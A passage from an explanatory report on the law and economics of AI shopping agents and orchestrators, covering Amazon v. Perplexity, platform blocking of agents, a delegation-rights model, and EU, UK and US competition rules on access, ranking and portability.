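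Earlier cases didn't settle the matter either. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. Amazon relied heavily on that case, but the judges in 2026 pointed out that the earlier court had assumed Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it was authorized to. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court found no access where a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but in both cases the software maker's own servers didn't contact the website directly.

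The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could have made shoppers criminals for using an AI browser, and courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The court said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's interpretation would also discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites.

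Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

Amazon lost its injunction, but the case isn't over. The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." In a footnote, it said Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Amazon could also bring claims for trespass or unfair competition.

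LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ suggests that such claims can succeed. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was probably not hacking. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

A contract claim against Perplexity is harder to bring if only the shopper agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them or wrongly caused shoppers to break them. Amazon could instead suspend the shoppers' accounts or sue them, but few shops want to do that to their customers. The contract-review firm would have even more reason to avoid it, since a customer who sends an agent to the firm's website still pays for reviews.

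In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that courts have sometimes held software makers responsible for what their customers did. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman thinks a court may treat an agent's maker as the one acting if the maker does enough to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much is enough.

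Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon could prove that they do, it would undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

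Unlike Comet, Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's computers, rather than the shopper's, would contact Amazon. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might reach a different result for an agent built this way. OpenAI's always-on agents also use their own cloud computers and browsers. The August ruling may therefore give the least protection to agents that keep working after the user shuts her laptop, even though these can take over the most work.

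### Blocking agents and charging them

A website can turn an agent away without going to court. The simplest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors the owner doesn't want. In November 2025, Amazon added two OpenAI crawlers to its file, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. But the file isn't legally binding and a crawler can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

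Popular apps in China stopped an agent more effectively. In December 2025, ByteDance released an assistant, built into a phone made with ZTE, that could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, WeChat had logged some users out, and shopping and payment apps had also put up obstacles. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps and some games. A phone agent that can't use WeChat or pay for things is much less useful, so these companies got most of what they wanted without a lawsuit.

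Business-software companies can use their developer terms to refuse access to outside agents and developers. SAP's policy, for example, is to admit only agents that use an architecture it endorses. In May 2025, Salesforce changed Slack's terms to stop outside developers from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. That made it harder for companies such as Glean to build a search tool covering all of a customer's workplace software. Salesforce cited data security, but it also sells AI search for Slack.

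Charging agents is a milder response than blocking them. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a system that lets a website quote a price to an AI crawler and turn it away if it doesn't pay. Salesforce's plan to register outside agents could also lead to charges for using customers' accounts.

A fee can make sense where agents use a service without seeing the ads that help pay for it. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Suppose a shop earns $2 in commission and $1 from ads on an ordinary order, but no ad money when an agent places it. A $1 fee would replace the lost ad money, and the agent's user would still benefit if the agent saved her more than $1 worth of time. A $20 fee would amount to a refusal, because almost nobody would send an agent. A shop with its own shopping agent has a reason to set the fee too high.

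### A right to act through an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a person may use her account through an agent. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use her existing privileges. She can withdraw it at any time, the agent acts only as her representative, and it can't do anything that she couldn't. The right would not allow an agent to defeat security checks or collect data in bulk, or give the agent's maker its own claim to enter a website.

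The model has three parties: a user, an agent's maker and a platform. Each invests before knowing how they will share the gains. The user sets up her work for the agent, the maker adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform invests in things like fraud prevention. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

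A shop's power to block an agent can deter the agent's maker from investing, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose the maker can spend $45,000 adapting its agent to a shop, which would create gains of $120,000. If the shop can block the agent, all three parties must agree before any of them gains, so each gets a third. The maker's share would be $40,000, less than it would have to spend, so it doesn't invest.

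Now suppose the user has a right to delegate, and that she and the agent could obtain $90,000 of the gains without the shop's cooperation. Under the same rule, the maker and the user would each get $55,000 and the shop $10,000, so the maker would invest. Without that right, the shop's veto creates the hold-up problem described earlier.

But the agent might also do damage. Suppose it exposes other customers' data, at an expected cost of $30,000, of which the maker would bear only $3,000. Better security would prevent this for $8,000, but the maker wouldn't pay for it voluntarily because it would save only $3,000. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, which would protect access only for agents that meet a checkable standard.

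| Who controls access | What the agent's maker does | Maker's profit | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | Doesn't invest | $0 | $0 |
| The user | Invests, without better security | $7,000 | $45,000 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | Invests, with better security | $2,000 | $67,000 |

The standard has to be affordable. If meeting it cost $12,000 instead of $8,000, the maker would lose $2,000 by investing, and the result would be the same as if the shop had a veto.

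Zhang and Xu think the best arrangement depends on the service. A user's right to delegate does more good where most of the value comes from her own preparation and a capable agent. A platform's veto is easier to defend where agents could harm people who never agreed to their use, as on a social network, where an agent that reads one person's messages also reads her friends'. Their simulations favour certification, but rely on assumed values that Zhang and Xu don't present as estimates of any real dispute.

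The model fits Amazon and a start-up better than it fits ChatGPT and a small website. If the contract-review firm were in the shop's place, a right to delegate would cut its share of the gains from $40,000 to $10,000, and it would have less reason to improve the service the agent uses. The right would give more freedom to the firm's customers, but also to the orchestrator that already decides where they send their contracts.

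### What Google Shopping decided

The contract-review firm may have more to fear from losing an orchestrator's business than from unwanted visits. The main European precedent on favouring one's own product is *Google Shopping*, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google showed its own price-comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search results, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival services down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page.

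The Commission found that traffic from Google to certain rivals had suddenly dropped by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the Commission opened its investigation.

Favouring your own product isn't always illegal in the EU. The court looked at the circumstances, including Google's overwhelming share of searches and its use of different rules for its own service. It also considered that rivals got a large part of their visits from Google and couldn't effectively replace that traffic. Google argued that the Commission should have used the stricter test for refusing access, which asks whether rivals could survive without that access. The court disagreed because Google had let its rivals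 into the results and then treated them worse.

A firm that offers contract review through ChatGPT could make a similar argument if OpenAI launched its own reviewer and sent it most of the requests. The firm would first have to show that OpenAI was dominant. European courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and the Commission has considered it unlikely below 40%. ChatGPT had 42% of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the US in early 2026, but a European regulator would need European figures. It would also have to decide whether search engines belong in the same market.

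Bias would also be harder to prove with an orchestrator than it was with Google. Investigators could see Google's box on the page, and Google had exempted its own service from the algorithms that demoted rivals. An orchestrator's bias might come from the model itself, and investigators might find no such exemption.

In a later case, closer to a complete refusal to connect, Google had kept an Italian app for charging electric cars off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that refusing to connect an app can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform, provided the platform's owner is dominant and designed it for other companies' apps. The owner can still refuse if a connection would endanger security or is technically impossible. Otherwise, it must develop what the connection needs within a reasonable time,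 and can charge a fair price. ChatGPT is open to other companies' apps, so this precedent would help a rejected firm more than *Google Shopping* would, but again only if OpenAI were dominant.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to avoid such long cases. It sets duties in advance for companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, which then have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. The services it covers include "virtual assistants", and the definition fits orchestrators well: software that processes requests and gives access to other services in response.

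The definition of ranking also fits, because it covers cases where a service presents only one result. If ChatGPT became a designated virtual assistant, the contract-review firm could rely on several of the DMA's duties.

| The firm's problem | What the DMA would require of OpenAI | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT favours OpenAI's own reviewer | Ranking on fair and non-discriminatory terms | How to prove that a model's choice was biased |
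| OpenAI uses the firm's data to build a competing reviewer | No use of non-public data from the firm or its customers to compete with it | Requests that never reached the firm |
| The firm sees only its own calls | Free access to data about customers' use of its tool | How many requests went to rivals |
| Customers can't take their history elsewhere | Free and continuous transfer of their data | Whether another orchestrator can use it |
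| OpenAI's reviewer can use features that the firm's tool can't | Free access to the same features | Limits needed to protect the system's integrity |
| OpenAI forbids lower prices on the firm's website | No such clauses | A lower ranking for firms with few completed sales |

The DMA also requires fair general conditions of access, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. A virtual assistant's owner could so charge tool providers high fees, unless the European Commission treated the assistant's app directory as an app store.

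By the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated ChatGPT or any other virtual assistant under the Digital Markets Act. A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, and it reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in 2025.

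The obstacle to designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper is the threshold of 10,000 business users. If only companies with apps in ChatGPT counted, OpenAI would probably fall short, since its agents could use only a little over 4,000 apps in September 2026. Even if the number had passed 10,000 in 2026, OpenAI would not complete the required three full years until the end of 2028. The Commission can designate a company earlier after a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months.

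Google is in a different position because its search engine and Android are already designated services. In January 2026 the Commission began working out how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether AI chatbots qualify for a share of Google's search data. These proceedings could help OpenAI a lot but would do little for the contract-review firm, which needs access to the assistants' users.

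### Notice, reasons and portability

An older EU law, the platform-to-business regulation, applies to platforms of any size. Since July 2020, online marketplaces and app stores have had to explain the main factors that determine their rankings and disclose whether sellers can pay to rank higher. They must describe any special treatment they give their own products. They must give at least 15 days' notice before changing their terms and 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending a seller's access.

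These rules could already apply to parts of ChatGPT, such as its app directory, but they protect only businesses that sell to consumers through the platform. A contract-review firm that serves tenants and homebuyers might be covered, while one that sells to law firms would not. OpenAI also wouldn't have to announce a model update that halves the calls to a firm's tool, because that isn't a change in terms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws had made much of it unnecessary. That argument is weak for tool providers as long as the DMA doesn't cover the orchestrators they use.

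Portability has a wider legal basis. The EU's data protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a form that other software can read. Regulators have taken this to include records of a person's activity but not conclusions the company drew from them, so a ChatGPT user could take her conversations but perhaps not everything inferred about her. The EU's Data Act adds rights for customers of cloud services, which can include business software. Since September 2025, a customer has been able to leave with no more than two months' notice and take its data, and from January 12, 2027, the provider can't charge for the move.

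Neither law gives the contract-review firm its record of completed reviews in a form that another orchestrator must accept.

### British conduct requirements and US antitrust law

In Britain, a 2024 law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give "strategic market status" to a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA then sets conduct requirements for that company, which can cover matters such as fair ranking, notice and interoperability. None of these requirements applies until the CMA imposes it.

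In October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search. The designation covers the AI summaries and the conversational AI Mode on Google's search page but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA promised to keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requirements on fair ranking, data portability and publishers' control over how AI answers use their articles. These could help a firm that loses visitors to an AI summary, but not one whose service the Gemini app stops using. OpenAI did not have strategic market status at the time.

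The British approach suits a new technology better than a fixed list of duties, because the CMA could write a requirement specifically about routing. But the CMA has to investigate a company before it can impose a requirement, and tool providers would have to operate without one in the meantime.

US law gives tool providers less protection, with no general ban on self-preferencing and no general duty to explain rankings. In 2022 Congress considered banning self-preferencing by the largest platforms, but it never passed the ban. The Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reasoned that forcing companies to share what they have built could discourage both them and their rivals from investing. It left room for exceptions such as *Aspen Skiing* (1985),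 in which the owner of three ski areas was held liable for ending a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth.

An orchestrator that dropped a tool after years of profitable cooperation might look a little like the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*. The tool's owner would still have to prove that the orchestrator had monopoly power, or a dangerous likelihood of getting it, and that it had harmed competition as a whole. If the orchestrator had merely replaced one contract-review tool with another, the owner would have almost no case.

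US courts have been more willing to help AI companies against Google. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ordered it in September 2025 to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include makers of AI assistants. He also barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app. The ban on exclusive deals is the clearest restriction on a company with an orchestrator. It protects rival assistants seeking a place on phones, but it doesn't cover how Gemini selects its tools.

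Meta has been on both sides of such disputes. It wanted Muse to shop on Amazon, but in October 2025 it announced terms that would shut other companies' general-purpose chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms there while it investigated. As in the Google cases, the companies asking for help were AI providers that wanted to reach users through an older platform.

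### Whether the law should require access

The best argument for access duties is that tool providers can't protect themselves. Competition between orchestrators does little to protect a firm whose customers use only one, and an orchestrator with a competing tool has little reason to offer portability or routing figures voluntarily.

Security is the strongest reason for a website to refuse agents. An agent with access to a person's account can spend her money and read her documents, and the website may be unable to tell whether she or a criminal sent it. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help, but it would also make it easy for a website to block every agent, so a law that required identification would need to limit the reasons for refusing. The Android Auto ruling offers a model, since it allows refusal on security grounds only if the danger is real.

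Access duties can discourage investment as well as encourage it. OpenAI might spend less on finding good tools if it had to treat them all equally. Equal treatment is also difficult to define. Suppose one contract-review tool misses an important clause in 1% of agreements and another in 3%. An orchestrator that sent them the same number of requests would be fair to the firms but unfair to the users who got the less accurate tool. If it sent every request to the more accurate tool, a regulator would have to check how the orchestrator had measured the error rates, especially if the orchestrator owned that tool.

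Rules can also strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. If certifying an agent cost $500,000 a year, an orchestrator with 50 million users would pay one cent per user, while a start-up with 50,000 users would pay $10. A right to delegate would have a similar effect if it applied to every website, because the largest orchestrator would gain the most from access to all of them and would learn what customers did there. Requiring only large platforms to admit certified agents would reduce this danger. Amazon would have to let them in, while the contract-review firm could still refuse them.

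Duties to give information carry less risk than duties to give access. An orchestrator could tell each firm with a contract-review tool how many contract reviews users had requested that month, and how many went to outside tools, to the orchestrator's own tool or to no tool. It would not have to reveal its routing method or keep an unreliable tool. With those figures, a firm whose calls had halved could tell whether demand had fallen or the orchestrator's own tool had taken its business, and would have some evidence to show a regulator.
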